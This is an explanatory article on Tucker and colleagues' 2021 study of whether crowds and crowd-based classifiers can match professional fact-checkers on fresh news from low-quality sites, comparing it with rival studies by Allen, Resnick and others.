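# Joshua A. Tucker and colleagues' test of crowdsourced and machine-learning fact-checking of news

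## What did the study test, and how was it built?

Crowdsourced fact-checking means asking ordinary people, instead of professional journalists, whether published claims are true, and combining their answers into one verdict. In *Moderating with the Mob*, Godel, Sanderson and five colleagues (2021) tested this method on fresh news. They collected 12,883 ratings of 135 articles from American adults within 72 hours of each article's publication, then compared the combined ratings with the judgments of six professional fact-checkers. They concluded that neither the crowds nor machine-learning models that used the crowds' answers matched the professionals.

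Joshua A. Tucker, the last-named author, is a professor of politics at New York University (NYU) and a co-director of its Center for Social Media and Politics. Most of the team worked there, including the lead author, William Godel, then a doctoral candidate. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor, was at Stanford. The Hewlett Foundation supported the collaboration between the two universities, according to *It's Not Easy for Ordinary Citizens to Identify Fake News* (2020), the team's Washington Post article about the study's first months.

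### Too few fact-checkers, too late

Facebook has roughly 2 billion daily users, and the world has a few hundred fact-checking organisations. Sanderson and Tucker (2021) start from this mismatch in *A Modest Ox*, an essay about the study. David Rand, co-author of a rival study more favourable to crowds, also sees no way for fact-checkers to keep up with everything people post, according to MIT Sloan, which quotes him.

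The other problem is speed. Stories on social media tend to spread fast and then die out, so a late correction misses most of the readers. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues write in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023) that professional fact-checks often take days or weeks to come out, and that most false narratives never get one. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), a paper on the crowd system of the platform X, cites a report on midterm elections in which the median fact-check appeared four days after the narrative. Speed has remained a problem since the study. *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths*, a review of 21 studies from 2022 to 2025, describes professionals as generally more trusted but often slow.

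Crowdsourced fact-checking looks promising for platforms because they have many users, a representative sample of those users is harder to accuse of partisan bias than a newsroom, and the company is less directly involved in deciding what counts as fact. Facebook and Twitter had both announced programmes of this kind by the time the study came out.

### The ox

The usual argument for trusting a crowd goes back to 1907 and the statistician Francis Galton. Visitors to a country fair guessed the weight of an ox. Nobody got it right, but the average of all the guesses was off by one pound.

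In a simple model from *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021), each person's judgment is the sum of the truth, an offset that the whole group shares, and noise peculiar to that person. Averaging helps because it reduces the noise. If people judge independently, the typical size of the noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so 25 raters cut it to a fifth. Averaging does not reduce the shared offset.

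Sanderson and Tucker object to comparing fact-checking with guessing an ox's weight, because people who publish false stories design them to look credible, while nobody is disguising the ox's weight. In the model's terms, these publishers are trying to create an offset. This matters even more when the crowd votes than when its guesses are averaged. Suppose that 45 percent of the population believes a false story, 35 percent recognizes it as false and the rest cannot tell. A small crowd will sometimes get the right answer by luck, but a very large one will almost always get it wrong. Whether crowds can fact-check therefore depends on how often the most common belief about a new story is correct, which has to be measured.

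### Choosing the articles

The team built three streams of low-quality sources, meaning news sites that earlier research had identified as having published false stories. One stream leaned left, one leaned right, and one had no clear lean. Each day of the study, an algorithm selected the most popular article of the past 24 hours from each stream, and the team sent all three to about 90 respondents and to the fact-checkers.

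The site lists are in the *Supplementary Materials and Methods* by Aslett, Godel and colleagues for a sister study, *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News* (2023), which the same team ran through the same pipeline over the same winter. The lists contain 61 conservative sites, 58 with no clear lean and only six liberal ones. Aslett, Godel and colleagues attribute this imbalance to an asymmetry in who produces false news, which other researchers had also found. The six liberal sites, including Occupy Democrats and Palmer Report, supplied the whole left-leaning stream. The conservative sites include Infowars, the website of Britain's Daily Express and the Babylon Bee, which publishes satire.

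The team selected articles by popularity, using a fixed rule that they registered before collecting data. This kept them from choosing the articles themselves and yielded stories that many people were reading at that moment. Earlier experiments had mostly used articles that fact-checkers had already covered, or articles that the researchers picked or wrote themselves. The supplement describes a problem with each approach. Articles with an existing fact-check may be the most sensational ones and the easiest to check, researchers who pick by hand can introduce their own biases, and invented articles probably differ from real ones.

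With this design, the researchers could not control how many of the articles were false, since suspect sites also publish plenty of accurate news. The supplement lists 60 articles from low-quality sources, gathered on twenty days. The fact-checkers' most common answer was "true" for 32 of them and "false or misleading" for 20. Because of this mix, the team could not treat everything from a bad source as false.

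In its first months the project also included two streams of mainstream news, one liberal and one conservative, which the published analysis leaves out. Fact-checkers almost always rated mainstream articles true, so those articles add few false stories for a crowd to catch. Leaving them out also narrows the question to whether people can separate true from false stories within the output of dubious sites, which is harder than separating Infowars from the Associated Press.

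### 39 days or 45, 24 hours or 72

Sanderson and Tucker say that the study ran for 39 days, but 135 articles at three a day would take 45. The paper by Resnick and colleagues, who reused the early articles for their own experiment, clears up most of this. The first wave ran between 13 November 2019 and 6 February 2020 and produced 165 articles at five a day, which would take 33 days. The same paper gives the first wave only 31 days, which does not fit those figures either. Tucker's team analysed the 99 articles that came from low-quality sources, three for each of the 33 days, and later added 36 from a second wave, which would take another 12 days at the same rate. The total is therefore very probably 45 days, and the 39 looks like a slip.

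The sources also disagree about timing. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics states in its press release, *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?*, that respondents and fact-checkers judged each article "within 24 hours", while the paper's abstract gives 72 hours from publication. The two figures probably measure different things. An article could already be 24 hours old when the algorithm picked it. In the sister study, respondents then had 24 hours to answer, which puts the limit at 48 hours from publication. Aslett and colleagues report that their later experiments on the same pipeline had an extra day's delay, which brings it to 72. Sanderson and Tucker describe a 48-hour window for answering, which also brings the total to 72. So 72 hours is the outer limit for the whole study, and the 24-hour figure describes, at most, how long some people had to reply.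 Either way, the answers came in before the four-day mark, when the median fact-check appears.

### What counted as false

Nobody had fact-checked most of these stories, so the team needed its own way to judge whether they were true. It hired six fact-checkers from leading national news organisations, none of which was on the list of sources, and paid them $10 an article. In the sister study, most articles got ratings from five of the six.

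Respondents answered the question "What is your assessment of the central claim in the article?" by choosing true, misleading/false, or could not determine. They also rated the article on a seven-point scale. The fact-checkers, a small panel of journalists, chose from the same three categories, working quickly and at the same time as the respondents. The study labeled each article with the fact-checkers' most common answer, so "false" means that more of these journalists chose misleading/false than either other answer.

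The panel was unanimous on the label for a little over 45 percent of the sister study's articles. Its Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, was a moderate 0.40, and that figure includes the mainstream articles, which were easier. The fact-checkers also worked only from the internet. In their normal jobs they might spend much longer and telephone the original sources, but the team could not afford that. Sanderson and Tucker expect that the full process would have made the professionals agree more often, which would widen the gap between them and the crowd. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

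Professional fact-checkers disagree with one another, so it would be unfair to require a crowd to match their label every time. The team therefore used a professional benchmark, measuring how often one fact-checker agrees with the most common answer among the others. The rate was 72.8 percent. The benchmark excludes the fact-checker being tested from the comparison group because their own vote would help determine the answer they are supposed to match. A crowd passes if it agrees with the panel as often as one more fact-checker would.

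### Drawing the crowds

About 90 people in these crowds rated each article, without meeting or seeing one another's answers. They received the full text, not just the headline. In the first wave, they came from online panels run by the survey firm Qualtrics, with quotas for age, gender and education, and equal shares of liberals, moderates and conservatives. They also answered factual questions about politics, which the team used to score their political knowledge but did not give to the fact-checkers.

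To check whether people were just clicking through the paid survey, the team ran a parallel experiment on 13 false or misleading articles, in which 1,249 people could earn extra money for correct answers and 1,250 could not. The two groups answered almost identically, so lack of effort probably didn't hold respondents back, at least not the kind that a modest bonus would fix.

Afterwards the researchers drew groups of 1 to 25 from the respondents to each article, hundreds of times. Some of these crowds were random, some were ideologically balanced, and some contained only people with high political knowledge. To turn a crowd's answers into a verdict, the researchers used either a simple rule, such as taking the most common answer, or a classifier, a machine-learning model that used the crowd's answers to label articles false or not false.

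Redrawing in this way shows how a crowd's performance changes with its size and averages out the luck of any one draw, but it does not create new evidence. Two random crowds of 25 from the same 90 people will share about seven members, and there are still only 135 articles however many crowds the researchers draw.

### One article from start to finish

In a hypothetical example, six fact-checkers rate a story from the right-leaning stream headlined "City to Fine Residents for Flying the Flag". Four answer false or misleading, one answers true and one answers cannot determine. The story's label is the modal answer, false or misleading.

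The benchmark compares each fact-checker's answer with the mode, or most common answer, of the other five. On this article, four fact-checkers answered "false", one answered "true" and one answered "undetermined". The mode of the other five is "false" whichever fact-checker is left out, so four of the six agree with it, and a single fact-checker scores 67 percent.

Suppose 42 of 90 respondents answer false, 30 answer true and 18 cannot tell. One random draw of ten contains six votes for false, three for true and one undecided, so its verdict matches the label. Another draw has six votes for true, so its verdict is wrong. If 300 of 500 such crowds reach a verdict of false, crowds of ten score 60 percent on the article, a little below the fact-checker's 67 percent. Crowds of 25 would do better here because false is the most common answer among the 90 respondents, and a larger draw is more likely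 to reflect that. They would do worse if true were the most common answer. The scores are averaged over all 135 articles, and the resulting accuracy is compared with the benchmark.

When the panel splits three to three, there is no modal answer to use as a label. The problem is worse for the benchmark, because each fact-checker faces a three-to-two majority for the opposite answer among the other five, so all six count as disagreeing.

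In the sister study's list of 50 articles from January 2020, seven had splits like this and are marked as having no mode. Six of the seven came from low-quality sources. The list labels 34 of the other articles true, 8 false and 1 undetermined, but the supplement's text gives totals of 40, 8 and 2 for all 50, so the team seems to have counted six of the ties as true and one as undetermined. If the team treated ties the same way in the crowd study, a crowd that called one of those articles false would have been marked wrong on a story that had evenly divided the professionals.

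## How close did crowds and classifiers come to a fact-checker?

Crowds that simply voted fell about ten percentage points short of a single fact-checker, while the two best classifiers came within a point and a half. Sanderson and Tucker give these scores, each the share of articles on which a verdict matched the fact-checkers' label:

| Source of the verdict | Accuracy | Benchmark on the same articles |
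|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, random or politically balanced crowd | below 63% | 72.8% |
| Simple rule, crowd with high political knowledge | 64% | 72.8% |
| Classifier, 25 ordinary people | 68% | 69.4% |
| Classifier, 10 people with high political knowledge | 68% | 69.4% |

The benchmark drops to 69.4 percent in the classifier rows because those scores come from a different set of articles, on which the fact-checkers agreed with one another less often. The rise from 64 to 68 percent therefore does not show exactly how much machine learning added.

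### What a score of 63 percent is worth

How close the crowds and classifiers came to a fact-checker depends on how many of the articles were false. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), whose paper first appeared as *Informed Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation*, report that when fact-checkers split two to two on an article, Tucker's team counted it as "not misinformation". This suggests that every article counted as either misinformation or not. With only two categories, a rule that never flags anything scores quite well, because it is right about every article that the fact-checkers did not label false.

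If 20 of every 60 articles were false, as in the sister study, a rule that never labels an article false would be right 67 percent of the time. The share of false articles may have been higher in the crowd study. Aslett and colleagues ran one of their experiments with the same kind of pipeline for 33 days, the length of the crowd study's first wave. Before searching online, their respondents gave 1,010 ratings of false articles and 1,298 ratings of true articles from low-quality sources. With that mix, the same rule would be right about 56 percent of the time, or slightly more if undetermined articles count as not false.

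So the crowds' votes probably matched the professionals about as often as a rule that flags nothing. They could still have been useful. If 40 percent of the articles are false, a crowd that catches half of these but wrongly flags 30 percent of the true ones is 62 percent accurate. Flagging nothing is 60 percent accurate but catches no false articles. Accuracy counts a missed false article and a wrongly flagged true one equally, and Sanderson and Tucker give one accuracy figure per method without separating the two errors. Godel and colleagues conclude that crowds "provide some information on news quality", but that their performance varies a lot.

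### Balance and political knowledge

Crowds balanced between liberals and conservatives stayed below 63 percent, as did random crowds. But this is a weak test of political balance, because random draws from the first wave's evenly split pool were roughly balanced anyway.

Restricting the crowd to people with high political knowledge gained little more than a percentage point under the simple rules, or an article or two out of 135. With the classifiers, the restriction let 10 people do as well as 25. Both effects are small, but a rival study, *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021) by Allen, Arechar, Pennycook and Rand, also found that people with more political knowledge agreed more closely with fact-checkers.

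Godel and colleagues see this as a reason for caution about crowds that represent the whole population. A platform that admitted only knowledgeable users would have to test them first, and it would lose the protection against charges of bias that a representative sample offers. Those drawbacks seem to outweigh a gain of one or two articles in 135. Needing 10 raters instead of 25 is a better argument for restricting the crowd, if that result holds up.

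### What the classifiers added

The classifiers worked from people's answers, so a platform using them would still have to find 10 or 25 people to rate each article. The classifiers also needed labeled articles to learn from, and only the fact-checkers could label stories this new.

A classifier can catch false stories that a majority vote misses, even when both use the same answers. Suppose people tend to trust news stories, so that false ones rarely get more than 45 percent "false" answers, while true ones get about 20 percent. A majority vote would miss nearly all the false stories. A classifier could learn from earlier articles that anything above 35 percent is a warning sign, and flag those stories. This works when the bias is the same from one article to the next. If people were too trusting of some false stories and too suspicious of some true ones, no single threshold would correct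 both errors, and the classifier would need some other clue in the answers.

Published accounts conflict on whether a typical machine-learning model did better than simply combining people's answers. In its press release, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics said the models performed "significantly better" and "typically" improved on that approach. In an essay about six weeks later, Sanderson and Tucker called the results "slightly better" and wrote that most of the methods did not improve on the simple rules at all. In the paper's abstract, Godel and colleagues write that the models did better at identifying false news, which would be true whether a few of them succeeded or most did. The essay is more specific and includes scores, so two classifiers probably did better and most did not.

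These two were also the best of a larger number of methods, and the top scores in such a group partly reflect luck. If ten methods all had a true accuracy of 63 percent and each was tested on its own 135 articles, chance alone would put the best at around 69 percent. The real methods shared articles and respondents, so their scores would have been correlated and the effect of luck would be smaller, but it could still account for some of the improvement.

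The remaining shortfall, however, is tiny. A gap of 1.4 points would be two articles out of 135, or fewer in a smaller set, which is too few to show whether a classifier is worse than a fact-checker. Godel and colleagues conclude that neither voting nor machine learning reaches the professional level. Their case is reasonable for voting, but for the two best classifiers the evidence is about as consistent with no shortfall as with a real one.

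### Why more people helped so little

If people made their mistakes independently, a crowd of 25 should have done far better than 63 percent. If 25 people each have an independent 60 percent chance of being right about any article, the majority will be right roughly 85 percent of the time. With 101 such people, the figure rises to roughly 98 percent.

The fact-checkers' labels were uncertain, which would lower these numbers, but not by enough to explain how low they are. If the label is right 94 percent of the time, the crowd is right 85 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the crowd will still match the label on about 81 percent of articles.

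Suppose the same people are still right 60 percent of the time on average, but some articles are harder than others. On six articles out of ten, 80 percent of people get the answer right, and on the other four, only 30 percent do. A crowd of 25 will almost certainly be right about the easy articles and wrong about the hard ones. It therefore scores 61 percent, one point more than a single person, and adding another thousand people would not help.

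The real crowds, stuck near 63 percent, look much more like this second group. A large part of the crowd must often have misjudged the same stories.

The more favourable study, by Allen and colleagues, also found that adding people to the crowd helped only up to a point. They measured how well a crowd's average rating separated true articles from the rest, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen true article gets a better rating than a randomly chosen untrue one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC levelled off at a crowd of around 26 people, at 0.86 when people could see the article's source and 0.83 when they could not. These results are much better than those of Tucker and colleagues because of differences in the articles and the rating method.

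Many people can make the same mistake because they look for information in the same place. Aslett and colleagues had people search Google about news articles and recorded the results. Among those who searched about false articles, 38 percent saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15 percent for true articles. One false story's headline included the phrase "engineered famine". Searches that put "engineered" in front of "famine" returned at least one unreliable result 63 percent of the time, while searches for "famine" without it never did. Mainstream outlets were unlikely to use the phrase, so readers who searched for it were likely to find sites that supported the story.

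In another of their experiments, people rated a false article, searched online, and rated it again. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6 percent switched to "true", while only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false". If enough members of a crowd check a story this way, their errors will be correlated even though they never talk to each other. This can't fully explain the 2021 results, since people who don't search can also share a mistaken hunch.

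### Is the gap real?

Resnick and colleagues doubt that the study had enough articles to show a difference. They quote accuracies of 62 percent for a random crowd of 25 and 69 percent for the fact-checker, a gap they say chance could easily produce. If both had a true accuracy of 65 percent, a score based on 135 articles would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

The 7-point gap is calculated correctly, but it probably compares the wrong pair of numbers. According to Sanderson and Tucker's account, 69.4 percent is the benchmark for the classifiers' articles, and 72.8 percent is the benchmark for the simple rules. Using 72.8 percent makes the gap almost 11 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of 135 articles, the margin of error on the difference would also be about 11 points, so the result would be borderline.

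The fact-checker and the crowd judged the same articles, however, and this can narrow the uncertainty about the gap between them. The gap depends only on the articles that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the fact-checker matches the label on 98 of the 135 articles and the crowd on 84, a lead of 14. If the fact-checker alone is right on 24 articles and the crowd alone on 10, the lead has a margin of error of about 11 articles and is probably real. If those counts are 37 and 23, the margin is 15, and chance could explain the lead.

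Sixty is roughly what to expect if the crowd's successes are unrelated to the fact-checker's. That seems unlikely, because some articles are harder for everyone, and the crowd and the fact-checker will both tend to be marked wrong when the panel's label is a fluke. So the first case is probably closer to the truth, but even there the lead could be as small as 3 articles or as large as 25. To measure this properly, one can redraw the list of articles at random 500 times and compare crowd and professional on each list, as Resnick and colleagues did in their own experiment.

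Resnick and colleagues also object that the study compared the crowd with the whole panel, but compared each fact-checker with a panel one member smaller. The majority of a smaller panel is more erratic, which should make the benchmark too low and the crowd look better than it was. But counting ties as "not misinformation" could raise the benchmark, so they don't conclude whether it is too low or too high overall.

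Panel size probably has a small effect either way. If every fact-checker is independently right 80 percent of the time, which would produce about as much agreement as the team observed, a single fact-checker matches a panel of five on 76.5 percent of articles. Against a panel of four, the figure is 75.3 percent, about one point lower, if ties count as not false and a third of the articles are false. The smaller panel would raise the fact-checker's score only if fewer than a fifth of the articles were false, and the known shares are well above that. Correcting for panel size would therefore most likely widen the gap between the fact-checker and the crowds and classifiers slightly.

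Resnick and colleagues consider the small number of fact-checkers a bigger source of uncertainty than the number of articles. The benchmark is an average over six people. If five of them agreed with their colleagues 78 percent of the time and the sixth only 47 percent, the average would be 72.8, and a typical fact-checker would score about five points above the benchmark. If the six happened to think unusually alike, the benchmark would be too high. Redrawing crowds or articles doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every label comes from the same six fact-checkers. For the rival study's articles, Resnick and colleagues could check their results by swapping in the other team's fact-checkers. They could not do this for the articles from Tucker's team, because they did not have access to the fact-checkers' ratings.

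Sanderson and Tucker, however, expect that full fact-checking, including calls to sources, would have set a higher standard. Resnick and colleagues accept that more time or training could raise agreement among journalists.

Better checking would also improve the labels, so the crowd's score might rise too, but by less. In the simple model, if each fact-checker is right 90 percent of the time instead of 80, a single fact-checker matches a panel of five on 89 percent of articles, up from 77. A crowd that is right 65 percent of the time matches the panel on 65 percent, up from 63.

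This higher standard is the right one for judging how much of the truth a crowd can find. But the study was about verdicts within 72 hours, which is too soon for a journalist who needs a week to reach everyone involved.

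## Why did other researchers reach a more favourable answer?

In February and March 2020, two other teams asked crowds of Americans to judge news articles, and both concluded that ordinary people can do about as well as professionals. One of the teams used many of the same articles as Tucker's team.

### Headlines from Facebook

For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen and colleagues obtained 796 links from Facebook, whose software had favoured articles that concerned civic or health topics, looked likely to be false or were spreading widely. The researchers removed dead links and articles with no factual claim in the headline or lede (the opening sentence), then drew 207 of the rest at random. They recruited 1,128 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to rate 20 articles each. Half of these people saw only the headline and lede, and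 the other half also saw which site had published the article. The raters spent an average of 36 seconds on each article. Three freelance fact-checkers read the full articles and researched them.

Everyone scored the articles on seven 7-point scales, such as accuracy and bias, and the researchers averaged the seven scores into one rating. They calculated the correlation between the ratings of politically balanced crowds and those of the fact-checkers. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. Crowds of eight who saw the source reached 0.58, which was not significantly different from 0.62, and crowds of 22 reached 0.66, which was significantly higher. Crowds who didn't see the source needed 12 people to get about as close to 0.62.

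This comparison favours the crowd, because Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but each fact-checker with just one other. An average is less noisy than a single rating, so it is easier to agree with. If the three fact-checkers are equally reliable, a crowd that scores 0.66 against their average would score only about 0.57 against one of them. Allen and colleagues also compared the crowd with single fact-checkers in an appendix, and Resnick and colleagues point out that even a crowd of 50 did slightly worse there than one fact-checker. Still, it is impressive that people who glanced at a headline came so close to professionals who had researched the article.

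Allen and colleagues also turned the crowd's ratings into verdicts of true or not true. They found the cutoff that worked best on four-fifths of the articles and tested it on the rest. Crowds of 26 would be right 83 percent of the time on a set of articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous, and 74 percent of the time on a set where they disagreed. The fact-checkers were unanimous on about half the actual articles, so accuracy on the actual mix would be around 78 percent. Because the cutoff was learned from fact-checkers' labels, the fairest comparison is with Tucker's best classifiers, which were right 68 percent of the time, rather than his voting crowds, which were right 63 percent of the time. The gap is still ten points, but the two sets of articles may have contained different shares of true stories, which also affects accuracy.

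### The same articles, judged again

Resnick and colleagues gave articles from both studies to new raters. Their 368 articles included 98 of the 99 articles from low-quality sources that Tucker's team had analysed in its first wave. Mechanical Turk workers rated how misleading each article was, from 1 to 7, under three conditions. In the first, they skimmed the article for about a minute before rating it. In the second, they also spent up to five minutes searching for evidence for and against it, and pasted in the best link. In the third, they reviewed up to four links that people in the second condition had found, including the most popular ones among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each article got 54 ratings per condition, 18 from each political group.

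Four journalists rated the same articles after doing their own searches. The researchers scored each panel of workers or journalists by correlating its average rating with the rating of one journalist outside the panel. This removes the imbalance in the comparison by Allen and colleagues. A single journalist scored 0.65 and a panel of three journalists scored 0.73. The table gives the number of workers needed to match each score, rounded up.

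| Articles and condition | One journalist | Two journalists | Three journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 368, no research | 8 | more than 54 | more than 54 |
| All 368, own search | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| All 368, others' links | 4 | 14 | more than 54 |
| 98 low-quality, no research | 17 | more than 54 | more than 54 |
| 98 low-quality, own search | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| 98 low-quality, others' links | 5 | 14 | more than 54 |

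On the 98 low-quality articles, the journalists' ratings correlated at only 0.47 with one another, so matching a journalist was easier there. The figure of 17 workers is also uncertain. For all 368 articles, the estimate without research was 8 workers, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25, and the interval would normally be wider for only 98 articles. The result without research may therefore not conflict with Tucker's finding that 25 people fell short. The results for workers who did their own searches are much more certain and much more favourable to crowds.

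Facebook funded this study and sponsored two workshops where the research teams shared their designs and early findings. Paul Resnick, the first author, was a paid consultant to the company from May 2018 to May 2020, and the articles were rated during that time. Facebook was also developing its own crowd-review programme, so it had an interest in a good result for crowds. Resnick and colleagues disclose these ties. Their scoring method is stricter on crowds than Allen and colleagues' main one.

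### A vote or an average

Both of the more favourable studies used graded ratings, while Tucker's voting crowds had to produce a single verdict. Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, argue that crowd ratings track those of fact-checkers across many studies. They reanalysed the data from Allen's and Tucker's teams and attribute much of the disagreement to the difference between graded ratings and yes-or-no verdicts. Celadin, Capraro and colleagues (2023), in *Displaying News Source Trustworthiness Ratings Reduces Sharing Intentions for False News Posts*, summarise the result by saying that small crowds giving graded ratings do at least as well as a professional fact-checker on both data sets.

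Suppose ten people rate two stories from 1, completely false, to 7, completely true. All ten give a 6 to an accurate story about a new bus route. Six give a 5 to a false story about a poisoned reservoir, and the other four give it a 1. If any rating above 4 counts as a vote for "true", the majority calls both stories true. But the average ratings are 6 for the bus route and 3.4 for the reservoir, which puts the false story well below the accurate one. The four ratings of 1 outweigh the six ratings of 5 in the average because they are much further from the midpoint of 4.

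Correlation is also a more lenient test than a vote. If people rated every story two points too high, their ratings would correlate just as well with the fact-checkers' ratings, but a vote would miss many of the false stories.

A platform that wants to label stories false still needs a cutoff, however, and averages alone don't provide one. Allen and colleagues needed fact-checkers' labels to find theirs. A cutoff of 4 would correctly label the reservoir story false, but it would also mislabel an accurate story that sounded so outlandish that it averaged 3.3. The reanalysis doesn't change the poor result for voting, but it shows that the same people's answers contain information that is lost when they are reduced to votes.

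There are reasons not to rely on this explanation alone. Three of the four people behind the reanalysis also wrote the study by Allen and colleagues, and two of those three co-wrote the paper by Celadin and colleagues, whose summary gives no figures. The fact-checkers on Tucker's panel chose from three categories. Unless the reanalysis corrected for this, it compared a crowd's fine-grained average with one professional's coarse answer, which would favour the crowd.

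Allen and colleagues also repeated their analysis with people's categorical answers (true, misleading, false or not sure) and got similar but somewhat weaker results. This suggests that asking people for a category loses only a little information. More is probably lost later, when the answers are combined into a single verdict that is the same whether people split 13 to 12 or 25 to 0.

Yes-or-no scoring doesn't always give crowds low scores, either. In *Crowdsourced Fact-checking*, La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues (2024) compare earlier studies on yes-or-no accuracy and find scores from 57 to 84 percent. Some of that spread must come from differences between the studies other than the scoring method.

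### Harder articles

Sanderson and Tucker offer three explanations for their disagreement with Allen and colleagues. The first is the choice of articles. All the articles in Sanderson and Tucker's study came from low-quality sources, while Facebook's selection also included mainstream news. They cite preliminary, unpublished research in which people were significantly better at judging articles from mainstream sources.

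The Facebook articles came from better sites on the whole. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets, rated the sources of 59 of the 207 articles as mostly factual or better, 75 as mixed, and only 23 as low-quality or questionable. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not audit Facebook's selection, and that the company could have sent them easy articles to make crowds look good. To check, they ran their analysis on an older set of headlines picked by researchers, and crowds did substantially better on those. Facebook's articles were therefore harder than one set typical of academic research, though they could still have been easier than Tucker's.

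A mixture of good and bad sites also makes the name of the site more useful for telling true articles from false ones. In a real-time experiment, Aslett and colleagues showed some people the source of an article and hid it from others. When people had the full text, seeing the source made them 7 percentage points less likely to call an article from a low-quality site true, and 4 points more likely to call a mainstream article true. This helps when most true articles are from mainstream sites. But many articles from low-quality sites are true, and distrust of the site lowers belief in those as well. In Tucker's set, the name of the site could help much less.

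Resnick and colleagues provide the best test of this explanation because they had the same kind of raters judge both the Facebook articles and Tucker's low-quality ones. Without research, it took 8 raters to match a journalist on the Facebook articles and 17 on the low-quality ones. When raters did their own searches, it took 4 on either set. The low-quality articles were clearly harder, but for journalists as well as raters. The choice of articles can therefore explain much of why Tucker's scores were low overall, but less of why the crowd trailed the professionals.

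### Three days or several months

Tucker's respondents judged stories that were at most three days old. According to Sanderson and Tucker, many of the articles used by Allen and colleagues were months or years old, and their accuracy was well established by then. Resnick and colleagues also collected their ratings weeks to months after publication, and they accept that crowds might do worse with fresh news.

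Tucker's team later ran two experiments, reported by Aslett and colleagues in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, that showed the same articles to different people, first within 48 hours of publication and then three to six months later. Searching online raised the share of people who believed the false articles by 7.1 percentage points (a relative increase of 22 percent) when the articles were new, and by 6.6 points (18 percent) when they were old. These figures imply that, before searching, about 32 percent of people believed the false articles when they were new and about 37 percent did months later, so there is no sign that time made people better at spotting them.

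How new a story is could still affect the gap between crowds and professionals. A trained journalist may be better at checking a story before anyone else has written about it, and may lose that advantage once a fact-check is easy to find. Testing this would require fact-checkers to judge the old articles again alongside a crowd, but Aslett and colleagues compared only the public's answers.

Studies that used short statements instead of articles give mixed hints about whether recent claims are harder to judge. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021), in *Can the crowd judge truthfulness?*, found that crowds accurately judged very recent statements about COVID-19, although they also had to provide evidence for their answers. La Barbera and colleagues suspect that older statements are harder, not easier, to judge, and that some crowds did badly because their statements were years out of date.

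### Headline or full text

Allen and colleagues showed people only a headline and lede, while Tucker's respondents got the whole article. Sanderson and Tucker list this among the differences that may explain the results, but this difference makes the disagreement harder to explain.

Aslett and colleagues directly tested the effect of showing people the full article, within 48 hours of its publication. When the source was hidden, people who received the full text were 8.9 percentage points more likely to match the fact-checkers than people who received only the headline and lede. The advantage was 5.9 points when the source was visible. The results also held on a seven-point scale. The crowds in Tucker's study would therefore probably have done worse with only headlines, and those in Allen's study would probably have done better with full articles.

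### Searching for evidence

Resnick and colleagues' results suggest that crowds do much better when people search for evidence. On the low-quality articles, searching cut the number of workers needed to match one journalist from 17 to 4. In large crowds, people who searched for themselves also did better than people who reviewed links found by others. Resnick and colleagues suggest that reading the same few links led people to make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

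Aslett and colleagues found in all five of their experiments that searching made people more likely to believe false articles, by 5.7 to 10.7 percentage points. The increase was largest in the experiment that used a browser extension to confirm that people had searched.

Timing doesn't explain the conflicting results, since the effect was about as large three to six months after publication as in the first 48 hours. The wording of the instructions probably doesn't either. Resnick and colleagues told people to look for both supporting and challenging evidence, which may have helped, but Aslett and colleagues found similar effects when they tried different instructions in an additional experiment.

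The two findings are easier to reconcile after looking at true articles, because searching raised belief in those too. For articles from low-quality sources, the increases in the first three experiments were:

| Experiment | True articles | False articles |
|---|---|---|
| First, within 48 hours | 10.5 points | 5.7 points |
| Second, within 48 hours | 8.1 points | 7.1 points |
| Third, after 3 to 6 months | 11.5 points | 6.6 points |

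In each case, belief in true articles rose by more. Suppose 50 percent of people believe a true story and 30 percent believe a false one, and searching raises these shares to 60 and 36 percent. More people now believe the false story, but the gap between the two has grown from 20 points to 24. A correlation with journalists' ratings rises when the gap widens but is unaffected by a general rise in belief. Resnick and colleagues could therefore see an improvement even if their raters had become more trusting of false articles. This is probably only part of the answer, since the gap widened by just one point in the second experiment, while Resnick and colleagues measured a large improvement.

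Differences between the raters may explain some of the rest. Resnick and colleagues admitted only people who passed a quiz on the instructions and answered at least two of four knowledge questions correctly. About 41 percent of those assigned to the no-research condition qualified, compared with 28 percent of those assigned to search, where the instructions were more complicated. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that the searchers may have been more careful or skilled to begin with.

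Skill matters a lot in searching. Aslett and colleagues found that when people pasted a false article's headline or web address into Google, 77 percent of the searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21 percent of other searches about false articles. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search this way, and a strict qualification test might have screened many of them out.

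Searching can also reduce belief in false information when good information is easy to find. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after looking for information online. But the sample was small, and Aslett and colleagues found the opposite effect with articles about COVID-19, so searching doesn't always help, even on a well-covered topic.

Searching can't fully explain the more favourable results, because the raters in Allen's study did almost none. It mainly helps explain how the crowds in Resnick's study could match two or three journalists.

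### Different crowds

While Tucker's team recruited a broad range of Americans, Resnick and colleagues used people who regularly do online tasks for money, tested them first, and refined the rating page over several months. They also warned workers that predicting other raters' opinions too inaccurately would disqualify them, which may have encouraged them to take care over the whole task.

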